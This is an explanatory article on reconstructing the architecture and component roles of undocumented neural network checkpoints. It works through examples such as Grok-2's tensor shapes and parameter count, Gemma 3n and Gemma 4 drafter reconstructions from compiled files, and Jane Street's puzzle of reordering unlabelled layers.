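# Inferring the architecture and component roles of an undocumented neural network checkpoint

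## What a checkpoint contains and what it leaves out

A checkpoint is a file that holds a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the training data. The weights are usually stored as a list of named tensors, which are blocks of numbers with a fixed shape, such as 4,096 rows by 1,024 columns. The calculation that combines the tensors is in program code, normally in a separate file. Whoever publishes a model usually supplies that code or at least names a known design. Without either, anyone who wants to run or study the network has to reconstruct the calculation from the numbers. A user on the forum of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, faced this problem and asked *How to find back the architecture of a pytorch model*. The download held a dictionary of weights, and the configuration file beside it did not name the type of model.

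*Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the software library PyTorch, prints the checkpoint of a small image classifier. The network has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and three fully connected layers. The printout has ten entries, a weight tensor and a bias tensor for each layer. The code also replaces negative values with zero after four of the layers (the ReLU function), shrinks the image grid twice by keeping the largest value in each two-by-two patch, and flattens the grid into a list before the fully connected layers. PyTorch saves nothing for these steps because they have no learned values. To load the file, a user must first build the network from its code and then fill in the saved numbers.

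The shapes give some evidence of the missing steps. The second convolution produces 16 channels and the next layer expects 400 inputs, which makes 25 values per channel, or a 5-by-5 grid. On a 32-by-32 image, two convolutions with 5-by-5 filters moving one pixel at a time would leave a 24-by-24 grid, so something must shrink it further. But the next layer would expect 400 inputs whether the code keeps the largest value in each patch or the average, so it is impossible to tell which from the shapes alone.

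The information stored with the tensors depends on the file format. A file in the common safetensors format opens with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* presents the lack of executable content as a security feature, since loading such a file cannot run hostile code. It also means that the file does not include the network's calculation. GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, can store more. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, requires the name of an architecture, such as "llama" or "gpt2", and a list of basic quantities for each architecture. The specification mentions a stored computation graph only as a possible future extension, so the program that opens the file needs its own implementation of the named architecture.

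Researchers encounter these gaps in several ways. Some companies release weights with little documentation. Raschka's *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures* (2026) finds that technical reports are less detailed than they used to be, and users in amgadhasan's thread *What do we know about the architecture so far?* worked out Grok-2's architecture from its tensor shapes. Models for phones and browsers may come in compiled form, like the Gemma 3n file in SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n*, or under an uninformative name, like the weights.bin file that Chrome downloads, which contains Gemini Nano according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). People also sometimes dispute where a file came from, and its labels may not resolve the dispute because GGUF's fields for the author and parent model are optional.

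### One token's path through a transformer

Most of these files hold transformer language models, and nearly all of those are decoders, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, points out how similar recent models still are in structure to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One description, with variations, covers most of them. *Mistral weights, with shapes*, a listing for a model from Mistral AI, gives the sizes for a worked example.

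A tokenizer, a separate program with its own data, splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The Mistral model has 32,000 possible tokens. Each number picks out one row of the embedding matrix, and the 4,096 values in that row are the starting value of the token's residual stream. The residual stream is the vector that the network keeps for each token and to which every later layer adds its output. Its length is the width of the model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and what one layer adds stays available to all later ones unless some layer cancels it.

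The stream then passes through a stack of blocks with the same structure, each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer. In most current models, each layer works on a rescaled copy of the stream's vector. LayerNorm, the older rescaling method, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned number, and these numbers form a vector called the gain. Rescaling a layer's input is called Pre-LN. Early transformers rescaled after adding the layer's output to the stream (Post-LN), and some models now rescale both the input and the output of a layer (Peri-LN).

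An attention layer moves information between tokens. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For every token, each head multiplies the rescaled vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head then scores the current token and each earlier one by taking the dot product of that token's key with the current token's query. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses these weights to average the values. An output matrix converts the average into a vector of full width, which the code adds to the residual stream. Apart from the restriction to current and earlier tokens, none of these steps depends on word order. Many models therefore use RoPE, or rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that grows with position. Two coordinates that rotate together form a rotary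 pair.

PyTorch code usually concatenates the outputs of all heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into one block per head and summing the results gives exactly the same output. So a head is a real unit of the calculation, even though the checkpoint stores it only as slices of four larger tensors. They also pair the matrices within each head. The query–key product determines which positions the head attends to, and the value–output product determines what it adds to the stream from those positions. Many works, including *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

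In the Mistral listing, the query matrix has 4,096 output coordinates, while the key and value matrices have 1,024 each. The difference comes from grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. If all heads are the same size, four query heads share each pair of key and value heads.

The MLP layer processes each token separately. It expands the vector from 4,096 to 14,336 values, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to 4,096. Each of the 14,336 intermediate values is a neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron's input weights as a pattern detector and its output weights as the vector that the neuron adds, in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. Many large models replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, in which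 a small router network selects a few of several parallel MLPs for each token. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) records two new mixture-of-experts models in October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark Open with 816 billion parameters and Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 with 78 billion.

After the last block, the model normalizes the residual vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for each of the 32,000 tokens. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

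### The equation of one block

Ferrando and colleagues write the block in a simple form, without normalization, rotation or the gate that most current MLPs have. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls its additive formula "intentionally schematic". Running the network requires the missing parts, so the block below includes them. It follows the style of Llama, Meta's widely copied design. Vectors are rows, $x_i$ is the residual vector of the token at position $i$ as it enters the block, $y_i$ is the same vector as it leaves, and $d$ is the width.

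$$N(x; g) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \varepsilon}}, \qquad \hat{x}_i = N(x_i; g_1)$$

$$a^h_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{\rho_i(\hat{x}_i W_Q^h)\cdot \rho_j(\hat{x}_j W_K^h)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

$$m_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, \hat{x}_j W_V^h W_O^h, \qquad \hat{m}_i = N(m_i; g_2)$$

$$y_i = m_i + \bigl(\varphi(\hat{m}_i W_{\text{gate}}) \odot \hat{m}_i W_{\text{up}}\bigr) W_{\text{down}}$$

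The first line is RMSNorm with gain $g$, where $\odot$ means coordinatewise multiplication. The second gives the attention weight of head $h$ from position $i$ to position $j$, where $\rho_i$ is the RoPE rotation for position $i$ and $d_h$ is the dimension of each head. The third line adds the outputs of all heads to the stream, and the fourth adds the output of the MLP. The MLP makes two expanded copies of the vector, applies the nonlinear function $\varphi$ to one, and multiplies the result by the other. With grouped-query attention, all heads in a group share the same $W_K^h$ and $W_V^h$.

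Most of these symbols correspond to a tensor in the checkpoint. The table lists each tensor's usual name on Hugging Face, the name ggml recommends for GGUF files, and its size in Mistral. PyTorch stores a matrix with its outputs as rows, so each matrix in the file is the transpose of the one in the equation. Each attention tensor contains all heads.

| Symbol | Hugging Face name | GGUF name | Shape |
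|---|---|---|---|
| embedding | embed_tokens | token_embd | 32,000 × 4,096 |
| $g_1$ | input_layernorm | attn_norm | 4,096 |
| $W_Q$ | q_proj | attn_q | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| $W_K$ | k_proj | attn_k | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| $W_V$ | v_proj | attn_v | 1,024 × 4,096 |
| $W_O$ | o_proj | attn_output | 4,096 × 4,096 |
| $g_2$ | post_attention_layernorm | ffn_norm | 4,096 |
| $W_{\text{gate}}$ | gate_proj | ffn_gate | 14,336 × 4,096 |
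| $W_{\text{up}}$ | up_proj | ffn_up | 14,336 × 4,096 |
| $W_{\text{down}}$ | down_proj | ffn_down | 4,096 × 14,336 |
| final gain | norm | output_norm | 4,096 |
| unembedding | lm_head | output | 32,000 × 4,096 |

The table has no rows for $\varepsilon$, $\varphi$, the speeds of the rotation $\rho$, the head size $d_h$ or the rule $j \le i$, which are all parts of the equation. It also leaves out the plus signs and the order of the steps.

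### Structure, settings and roles

An undocumented checkpoint leaves three kinds of questions open, and each calls for different evidence. Questions about structure concern which arrays connect to which, and in what order. Questions about settings concern the constants and functions that the calculation uses but the file does not store as weights. Questions about roles concern how a component contributes to the model's behaviour, such as whether a particular head copies names from earlier in the text.

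The names and shapes of a checkpoint's tensors reveal most of the network's structure. A name like "layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight" needs little interpretation, but naming conventions vary between programs. vLLM, a program for serving language models, packs the query, key and value matrices into one tensor, "qkv_proj", and the gate and up matrices into another. If the names are missing, shapes narrow the options but don't always identify each tensor. In the Mistral model, the key and value matrices have the same shape, as do the query and output matrices, and the gate and up matrices. Swapping the matrices in any of these pairs gives a network that runs without an error message but computes something different.

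Weight statistics can sometimes resolve such ambiguities. The normalization code in *NextStep-1-Large / models /llama_model.py* sets every entry of the gain to one before training, whereas a bias usually starts at zero. A vector of 4,096 numbers clustered around one is therefore more likely to be a gain than a bias, although training can move either far from its initial values.

The same code shows which values are weights and which are settings. It registers the gain as a trainable parameter, which PyTorch saves, and keeps $\varepsilon$ as an ordinary number, which PyTorch does not save. The Llama code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.q_align.modeling_llama2* creates three MLP matrices and looks up $\varphi$ by name in a configuration file. vLLM computes the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$ in one line of code. If the configuration is lost, the head size is ambiguous, because 4,096 query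 coordinates could be 32 heads of 128 or 64 heads of 64, and the 1,024 key coordinates fit both. GGUF requires entries for the number of heads and $\varepsilon$ in Llama models. It does not require the base frequency of the rotation, so a program that finds no value for it must use a default or stop.

Running the network is the main test of a setting. A researcher builds each candidate version, feeds it ordinary text and measures the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the token that comes next. Lower is better. Guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.4, and a badly wrong reconstruction tends to score near or above that figure. Small mistakes are harder to catch. For example, a slightly wrong $\varepsilon$ matters only where the mean square of the vector is tiny, so the loss may hardly change. In the forum thread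 *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one respondent proposes testing every standard activation function this way, but suspects that a network might keep working with the wrong one.

A low loss does not show what each component does. Every head in a model uses the same equation, so even the full code and configuration would not show what a particular head is for. Weight statistics also offer hints about roles. Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, so that each neuron subtracts from the residual stream much the same pattern that it detects. They read this as possible "memory management", in which the neurons clear information that later layers no longer need, but they allow that such neurons may delete only under certain conditions. The weights alone are not enough to determine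 how often those conditions arise.

Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes on a particular text, such as the attention weights of a head or the output of a neuron. They are easier to interpret because the residual stream is additive. If the scale of the final normalization is held fixed, the logits are a sum with one term for each head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues use this sum to measure how much each component contributes directly to a prediction. This measure leaves out indirect effects, where a head changes the stream and a later layer responds to the change.

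The claim that a head copies names is a claim about cause and effect, and *From Approximation to Emergence* also treats claims about circuits (groups of components that work together) as causal. A head may attend to names in every example and still have little influence on the output, perhaps because other heads supply the same information. Researchers test the claim with ablation, in which they remove the head's output, or replace it with its output on some other text, and see whether the model's prediction of the name gets worse.

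## Reading layer structure from tensor names, shapes and counts

Grok-2, a language model that xAI trained in 2024, is a useful worked example because xAI published its weights without describing the architecture. The accompanying page, *Grok 2*, gives little more than instructions for downloading the weights (42 files, about 500 GB) and running them on eight graphics processors. The download includes a configuration file, which users interpreted differently, but most of the structure can be inferred from the tensor list alone.

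### From the tensor list to a block diagram

The embedding is usually the easiest tensor to find. One of its sides is far longer than any other in the file, and it occurs once or twice rather than once per layer. In Grok-2 it measures 131,072 by 8,192, which suggests a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and a width of 8,192. Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream, so if the width is 8,192, that number should be one side of nearly every matrix and the length of most gain vectors. The vocabulary figure is only an upper limit, because some rows may not represent text. Hugging Face's *Gemma3n*, the documentation for a small Google model, gives 262,400 rows for the embedding, of which the last 256 are special entries for images and audio.

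If the tensor names include layer numbers, the model's depth is the highest number plus one, since numbering normally starts at zero. If they don't, one can count how often each shape occurs. A shape that occurs twice in every block occurs twice as many times as there are blocks, so, leaving aside the few tensors outside the blocks, the depth must divide every count. Grok-2 has 128 matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, 128 of 1,024 by 8,192, and 64 of 8,192 by 32,768. The largest number that divides all three counts is 64. Its 257 vectors of length 8,192 also fit a depth of 64, with four in each block and one for the final normalization. This method works less well when the blocks differ, since a shape may then occur in only some of them.

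Within a Grok-2 block, the square matrices are the query and output projections, and the 1,024-row matrices are the key and value projections. The queries have eight times as many coordinates as the keys, so eight query heads share each key head, whatever the head size. If the query, key and value matrices were packed into one tensor, it would have 10,240 rows. The output projection would still have 8,192 columns, one for each query coordinate, so 8,192 of the packed rows would belong to the queries and the remaining 2,048 would be split equally between keys and values.

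A plain MLP has two matrices and a gated MLP has three, so the count shows whether there is a gate. If the gate and up matrices are stored as one tensor, its expanded dimension is twice the matching dimension of the down projection. Shapes identify the down projection but don't distinguish gate from up, and the names may not either. In Grok-2's experts, the matrices are named w1, w2 and w3, which vLLM's code treats as gate, down and up, respectively. In the earlier Grok-1, the same three matrices are named "linear", "linear_1" and "linear_v".

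A mixture of experts appears either as several sets of MLP matrices in each layer or as three-dimensional tensors with one dimension equal to the number of experts. It also needs a router, a matrix whose dimensions are the model's width and the number of experts. Grok-2's router is 8,192 by 8, much narrower than any other matrix in the file. Each Grok-2 block also has an ordinary gated MLP that all tokens pass through, usually called a shared MLP. The number of experts the router selects for each token, two in Grok-2, is a setting that doesn't affect the shape of any tensor.

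If the file has a second tensor with the same dimensions as the embedding, the model probably has a separate unembedding. If not, it most likely also uses the embedding as the unembedding, which is called tied embeddings. Even when a second tensor is present, the model may not use it. For example, when the configuration calls for tied embeddings, vLLM's Grok code uses the embedding and skips any stored unembedding. Comparing the values in the two tensors is a simple check, since an exact match means that one is a copy.

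For Grok-2, these steps lead to the following diagram:

```
token number
   |
embedding (131,072 x 8,192)
   |
64 blocks, each with
   norm -> attention (8,192 query, 1,024 key, 1,024 value) -> norm -> add
   norm -> shared MLP (32,768) + 2 of 8 experts (16,384)   -> norm -> add
   |
final norm
   |
unembedding (131,072 x 8,192)
```

The sizes in the diagram are more certain than the connections shown by the arrows. The positions of the four normalizations come from their names, such as "pre_attn_norm" and "post_moe_norm". The shared MLP and the experts all take and return vectors of 8,192 values, so their shapes would allow them to run in parallel, as drawn, or one after the other. vLLM distinguishes Grok-2 from Grok-1 partly by a setting called "residual_moe", which hints at the parallel arrangement.

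### Counting Grok-2's parameters

Counting parameters helps check the diagram, because every number in the file must belong to some component. In the Hugging Face thread that amgadhasan started, estimates of Grok-2's size ranged from about 250 billion to 314 billion parameters. The lowest came from dividing the 500 GB download by two bytes per parameter. A later count of 269.5 billion parameters would take up 539 GB, or 502 GB if a gigabyte means 2^30 bytes, as it does in many programs. The lowest estimate was therefore probably too low only because it assumed 10^9 bytes per gigabyte.

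One user read the configuration file as showing that Grok-2 had the same architecture as Grok-1, and wrongly concluded that it must also have the same 314 billion parameters, the highest estimate. An architecture's name specifies the kinds of parts in a model but not their sizes, and vLLM needs separate code for the two models anyway. According to a settings file for Grok-1, *configuration grok*, that model has a width of 6,144, and its eight experts each expand the vector to 32,768 values. With three matrices per expert and 64 layers, the experts alone account for about 309 billion parameters. Grok-2 is wider, but its experts are half as large in the expanded dimension.

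kimjohn gave a more careful answer in *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, listing a formula for each component and a total of 269,515,497,472 parameters. The same breakdown appears in amgadhasan's thread. The listed components add up to only 268,638,883,840, about 877 million less than the stated total. The formulas are correct, but two of the multiplications are wrong and one component is missing.

| Component | Calculation | kimjohn | Recount |
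|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding | 2 × 131,072 × 8,192 | 2,147,483,648 | 2,147,483,648 |
| Normalization gains | (4 × 64 + 1) × 8,192 | 2,101,248 | 2,105,344 |
| Attention | 64 × 2 × (8,192 + 1,024) × 8,192 | 8,791,261,184 | 9,663,676,416 |
| Shared MLPs | 64 × 3 × 32,768 × 8,192 | 51,539,607,552 | 51,539,607,552 |
| Experts | 64 × 8 × 3 × 16,384 × 8,192 | 206,158,430,208 | 206,158,430,208 |
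| Routers | 64 × 8 × 8,192 | not listed | 4,194,304 |
| Sum | | 268,638,883,840 | 269,515,497,472 |

The largest error is in the attention count, which should be 150,994,944 parameters per layer, not 137,363,456. After both corrections, the five listed components total 269,511,303,168 parameters, leaving 4,194,304 unexplained. That is exactly 64 × 8 × 8,192, which matches one router in each of 64 layers, with eight experts and a width of 8,192.

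The agreement is good evidence for the inventory because the total must have come from a source other than kimjohn's sum, probably an automatic count of the tensors in the files. A separate listing of xAI's model also gives 269.5 billion. The remainder is only about 0.0016% of the model, so it would not show up in a rounded total. In a smaller or less familiar network, a remainder like this could be the first sign of a component missing from the diagram.

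The same corrections lower kimjohn's active count, the number of parameters the model uses for one token, from 115,019,056,768 to 114,896,674,816. This count excludes three quarters of the expert parameters because the model selects two of eight experts for each token. Both figures round to 115 billion. Another user in the thread had estimated 30 billion, but the shared MLPs alone have more parameters than that.

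### Tensors split across eight devices

A correct total does not guarantee a correct division into parts. xAI saved Grok-2 for eight processors and cut each expert's matrices into eight pieces, so each processor holds 2,048 of that expert's 16,384 neurons. Each processor calculates its own neurons' contribution, and the expert's output is the sum of all eight. The files therefore contain 64 w1 tensors of 2,048 by 8,192 in each layer, rather than eight of 16,384 by 8,192.

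The router sizes show that these 64 pieces make up eight large experts, although someone who sees only the shapes could easily take them for 64 small experts. With 64 experts, the routers would hold 33,554,432 parameters in total, eight times the remainder in the count above. The model's total parameter count is the same under either reading, since the 64 pieces hold as many numbers as eight large matrices, but the active count differs. If the router chose two of 64 experts, the model would use about 70 billion parameters per token instead of 115 billion.

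Pieces of the same matrix share a name across several files, and huihui-ai's script *convert_safetensors.py* uses these repeated names to find and merge them. A program that stores tensors by name without handling duplicates would keep one piece of each matrix and discard the other seven. It would then report a model of about 89 billion parameters, with experts one eighth of their real size.

The script must also join the pieces along the correct axis. It stacks the pieces of w1 and w3 by rows, because each row belongs to one neuron, and joins the pieces of w2 by columns. It then compares the merged shapes with the expected ones, 16,384 by 8,192 for w1 and w3 and the reverse for w2. This check catches a join along the wrong axis but not pieces in the wrong order. If all three matrices had the same wrong order, the output would not change, because the order of neurons in an MLP is arbitrary.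 But if w2 had a different order from the other two, each neuron's input weights would be paired with another neuron's output weights, and every shape would still be correct. The commit log for llama.cpp's *model : add grok-2 support* records several attempts before the developers got the merging right.

### Recovering structure from compiled files

A compiled model may lack the tensor names found in a checkpoint, but it records the order of the calculation, which a checkpoint doesn't. Software for phones often stores a network as an operation graph, a list of elementary steps (multiply these two arrays, add this one, reshape the result) with the inputs and outputs of each. The graph still gives the order of the calculation even if the compiler has merged or rearranged some steps. Every weight tensor is an input to some step, so its place in the graph can help to identify it when its shape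 can't.

Google's Gemma 3n, a model for phones and laptops, first appeared in 2025 as a preview in TFLite, Google's compiled format. According to SourcePulse's summary of his project, the developer antimatter15 found that the package was an ordinary zip archive containing several TFLite components. He read their operations with a parsing library and used the language models Claude and Gemini to interpret them and draft equivalent PyTorch code. The draft could not run without changes, and he warned that it might contain errors. Without a working version, he could not test the reconstruction by its loss on ordinary text, so the main check is comparing it with what Google published later.

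His central finding was a mechanism called per-layer embeddings. In addition to the usual embedding, each token has a short vector for every layer, which the program can fetch from storage when needed instead of keeping the whole table in fast memory. Hugging Face's documentation confirms the mechanism and lists 256 values per layer for each of 262,144 tokens, with 35 layers, which makes about 2.35 billion parameters. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) states that the larger version of the model has 8 billion parameters but needs only about 4 billion of them in the accelerator's memory. The per-layer tables account for much of the difference. His finding was not entirely independent, because Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* had already named per-layer embeddings, but the graph supplied the details of how they fit into the network.

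The reconstruction also identified LAuReL blocks, which add a low-rank path to each layer. A full matrix from the residual stream back to itself would have $d^2$ parameters, where $d$ is the width. A low-rank path reduces the vector to $r$ values and then expands it, which takes only $2dr$ parameters. SourcePulse reports about 16 times fewer parameters. Hugging Face gives a width of 2,048 and a rank of 64, and $2048^2 / (2 \times 2048 \times 64)$ is exactly 16. This match is more convincing than a matching name would be, because it depends on having read the correct dimensions from the graph.

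Other parts of the reconstruction were less complete. Its author thought the image component was probably based on MobileNetV4, but Google used MobileNet-V5. Sanseviero and Ballantyne explain that V5 consists largely of V4 blocks on a much larger scale, so the guess was close. SourcePulse's summary does not mention AltUp, which vLLM implements as a prediction step before each transformer layer and a correction step after it. It also does not mention that the last 15 layers reuse keys and values from earlier ones. Both features should leave traces in an operation graph. MatFormer, another feature of Gemma 3n, is harder to find this way. Google trained a smaller model inside the larger one, which developers can extract by keeping half of each MLP's neurons and skipping some layers. The full model's graph looks the same whether or not the smaller model also works alone.

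A 2026 reconstruction of Gemma 4's drafter got further because it produced a model that runs. The drafter is a small companion network that proposes tokens for the main model to accept or reject. lainlives reports in *gemma-4-E4B-mtp-drafter* that Google left it out of the Hugging Face release but kept it in the version for phones. That package contained ten compiled components, including the drafter, which had 191 tensors. lainlives used the operation graph to match 42 of these to weights in a PyTorch model. The weights were small integers with separate scale factors and had to be converted. The normalization gains were already floating-point numbers but carried leftover scaling data, and applying it during conversion turned them all into zeros.

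This network would have been hard to interpret from shape rules alone. The drafter has query matrices but no key or value matrices, because it attends to keys and values that the main model has already computed. Its first three blocks have 1,024 query coordinates each and its fourth has 2,048, so counting only query matrices of the most common shape would give a depth of three instead of four. Another developer, mirifiuto, first read the fourth block as eight heads of 256 coordinates, but a reshape step in the graph shows that it has four heads of 512. Both readings give the same parameter count. The matrices in lainlives's description add up to just under 78 million parameters, which agrees with the reported size.

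lainlives tested the reconstruction by running it with the main model. The drafter's first proposed token matched the main model's choice 35% of the time. With 262,144 tokens to choose from, a badly wired network would almost never do this, so most of the structure must be right. lainlives attributes the remaining misses to the low precision of the phone weights and estimates that the original would reach about 80%, but without the original weights there is no way to rule out a small structural error. Modular's *max.pipelines.architectures.gemma4_assistant* lists the same depth and head sizes for the drafter design. Google's *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* also confirms the drafter's unusual input, the main model's last activations joined to a token embedding. However, it describes a step that lainlives does not mention, in which the drafter first picks likely clusters of tokens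 and then scores only the tokens in those clusters. Either the phone version lacks this step or the reconstruction missed it.

### Layers that exist only in code

An operation graph is enough when every operation is standard. *Achieving Zen*, by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, considers deployed models that include custom layers. The work is for forensic investigators, who may have to test a model without help from the company that built it. Earlier tools could recover the weights, layer types and connections from a computer's memory. But a custom layer's label and weights don't define what it calculates, so the investigator can't run the model.

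The tool ZEN also recovers the program. In the main example, an investigator has a copy of a running drone's memory. The drone's image recognition model has 34 layers and 9.3 million weights, and the whole system has 59,054 functions. ZEN keeps only the 342 functions that refer to the layer types in the recovered network. It then compares the network and its code with a library of known models. The closest match is YOLOv5, an open-source object detector. ZEN adds the nine new classes and eight new functions to an ordinary copy of YOLOv5 and changes three existing functions. The investigator can then run and modify the resulting model.

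Oygenblik and colleagues report that ZEN found the correct base model for all 21 models they tried. The code was important to this result, since comparing network structure alone gave the detector YOLOv8 and a variant of it a similarity score of only 0.46. The score was low because developers often change layer sizes and add layers when they adapt a model.

The method works only if the library already contains the model's ancestor and the system runs Python with a common framework such as PyTorch. The investigator also needs access to the memory of the running system, which must not be protected by hardware encryption. A downloaded checkpoint has no program in memory to recover, so the only evidence about a custom layer is its shapes, its values and the results of test runs.

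## Pairing and ordering layers that carry no labels

Tensor shapes distinguish the kinds of matrices in a network but usually not one block from another, because most blocks have the same shapes. If a file has lost its layer numbers, an analyst needs other evidence to work out which matrices belong together and in what order the blocks run. The trading firm Jane Street's puzzle *I dropped a neural net* isolates this problem. Solvers get 97 unlabelled linear layers from one network, the source code of a block, and a table of 10,000 inputs with the network's predictions. More than 100 people have solved it. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, describes a solution and tries to explain why it works.

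The network keeps a vector $x$ of 48 values, written here as a column, and each of its 48 blocks adds a correction $r(x)$:

$$x \mapsto x + r(x), \qquad r(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The network is roughly a transformer with only MLP layers and no normalization. By shape, the pieces fall into 48 input matrices of 96 by 48, 48 output matrices of 48 by 96, and a final layer of 1 by 48. There are 48! ways to pair the input and output matrices and another 48! ways to order the resulting blocks, which gives about $10^{122}$ combinations.

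### Matching the two halves of a block

Park first trained a network of the same design and multiplied the two matrices of each block. The products had clearly negative diagonals, while matrices from different blocks gave products with no visible pattern. This suggested a score for every possible pair:

$$d = \frac{|\operatorname{tr}(W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}})|}{\lVert W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}\rVert_F}$$

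The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The Frobenius norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Correct pairs scored between 1.76 and 3.28, and wrong pairs scored at most 0.58, so matching each matrix with its highest-scoring partner recovers all 48 blocks without running the network.

The trace also equals the sum, over the block's 96 neurons, of the dot product between each neuron's input weights and its output weights. A negative trace so computed means that neurons tend to subtract the pattern they detect, like the possible "memory management" neurons that Elhage and colleagues noticed in transformers. In a wrong pair, each dot product is between one neuron's input weights and another neuron's output weights, and the dot products mostly cancel.

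Park's explanation starts from stable gradients. If every block stretched or shrank small changes in its input, gradients would explode or vanish over 48 blocks, so Park assumes that a trained block preserves the size of such changes on average. Near a given input, the block multiplies a small change by $J = I + R$, where $R = W_{\text{out}}DW_{\text{in}}$ and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a one for each active neuron and a zero for each inactive one. The assumption is that $J^\top J$ averages to the identity matrix. Expanding it and taking the trace gives

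$$2\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{tr} R] + \mathbb{E}\lVert R\rVert_F^2 = 0$$

Park also assumes that each neuron is active on half of the inputs. The average of $D$ is then $\tfrac12 I$, and the equation becomes

$$\operatorname{tr}(W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}) = -\,\mathbb{E}\lVert R\rVert_F^2 < 0$$

A correction unrelated to the input would lengthen small changes on average, so the block must slightly oppose its input to keep their length constant. Park checked the activation rates on the network itself and took the condition on $J$ from earlier theory. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, but the measured traces, between −13.5 and −7.4, are far enough below zero to allow for some error.

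*Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD*, another solver's account, shows how much the trace contributes. Its score compares the singular vectors of the two matrices and equals $\lVert W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}\rVert_F$, the denominator of Park's score. With this score, only 4 of the 48 true partners ranked first, and the true partners' median rank was 12th. The solver still recovered every pair with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total score. This probably works because a matrix with large entries scores highly with every partner. A complete matching uses each matrix exactly once, so that advantage adds about the same amount to every matching's total.

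### Putting the blocks in order

Order is harder to recover because it has much less effect on the output. Whether block A or block B runs first, the network adds something close to $r_A(x)$ and $r_B(x)$. The results differ only because each block responds to the other's correction when it runs second. For small corrections, the difference between running A first and running B first is approximately

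$$R_B\,r_A(x) - R_A\,r_B(x)$$

Each term is a product of two small quantities, so the blocks nearly commute. A wrong pairing, by contrast, replaces the corrections themselves.

The weights give a rough first guess at the order. Park sorted the blocks by the Frobenius norm of $W_{\text{out}}$, smallest first, then swept repeatedly through the 47 neighbouring pairs, keeping each swap that brought the output closer to the original predictions. After six sweeps and 72 swaps, the mean squared error was zero. Park also tried starting from blocks sorted by the average size of their corrections on the raw inputs, and from a ranking fitted to 1,128 trial swaps, one for each pair of blocks.

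| Starting order | Error at the start | Sweeps | Adjacent swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of $W_{\text{out}}$ | 0.0759 | 6 | 72 |
| Average size of correction | 0.0368 | 13 | 122 |
| Ranking from trial swaps | 0.0030 | 5 | 37 |

Park does not explain why the ordering by norm needs fewer swaps than the ordering by size of correction, even though it starts with twice the error. An adjacent swap changes the relative order of only one pair, so the ordering by norm had at most 72 of the 1,128 pairs in the wrong order. It may have misplaced fewer pairs but more important ones, since the 30 swaps in its first sweep removed 92% of the error.

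The search could have got stuck in a wrong order, but it did not. In Park's trial swaps, 22 sets of three blocks gave circular results, with A before B, B before C and C before A. The solver in *Humpty Dumpty* used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse order to avoid getting stuck, and needed about 13,000 steps. In *I dropped a neural net*, Arkved reached an error of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ with the same norm and adjacent swaps as Park, but doubts that adjacent swaps would succeed from a random start.

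All three solvers could tell when they had finished, because the table includes the original network's predictions and the right order must reproduce them. If the table had only the true values that the network was trained to predict, the solvers would not know the lowest possible error, and a slightly wrong order might score as well as the right one.

### Pairing matrices in a transformer

Park's pairing score should separate correct pairs from random ones better in a wide transformer than in the puzzle's tiny network, if the negative diagonal is still there, so size may not be the main obstacle to using it on a transformer. In Park's analysis, the highest possible score is $\sqrt{d}$ and a random pair typically scores $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the transformer's width. At a width of 4,096, these values are 64 and 0.016.

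The design of the block matters more. Jane Street's solvers had the block's source code, whereas someone with an undocumented transformer may have to guess the activation function and the placement of normalization while also searching for the layer order. Normalization adds a gain vector to each layer, and these vectors need matching too. Most current MLPs also have a gate, which weakens the argument for a negative trace because it replaces the factor of one half with an average that varies between neurons and may be close to zero. The up and down matrices might still show the pattern. For the gate and down matrices, however, the sign is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of a neuron's up and down weights leaves the output unchanged but reverses that neuron's contribution to the trace. The score in *Humpty Dumpty* depends less on signs and might work better for these matrices.

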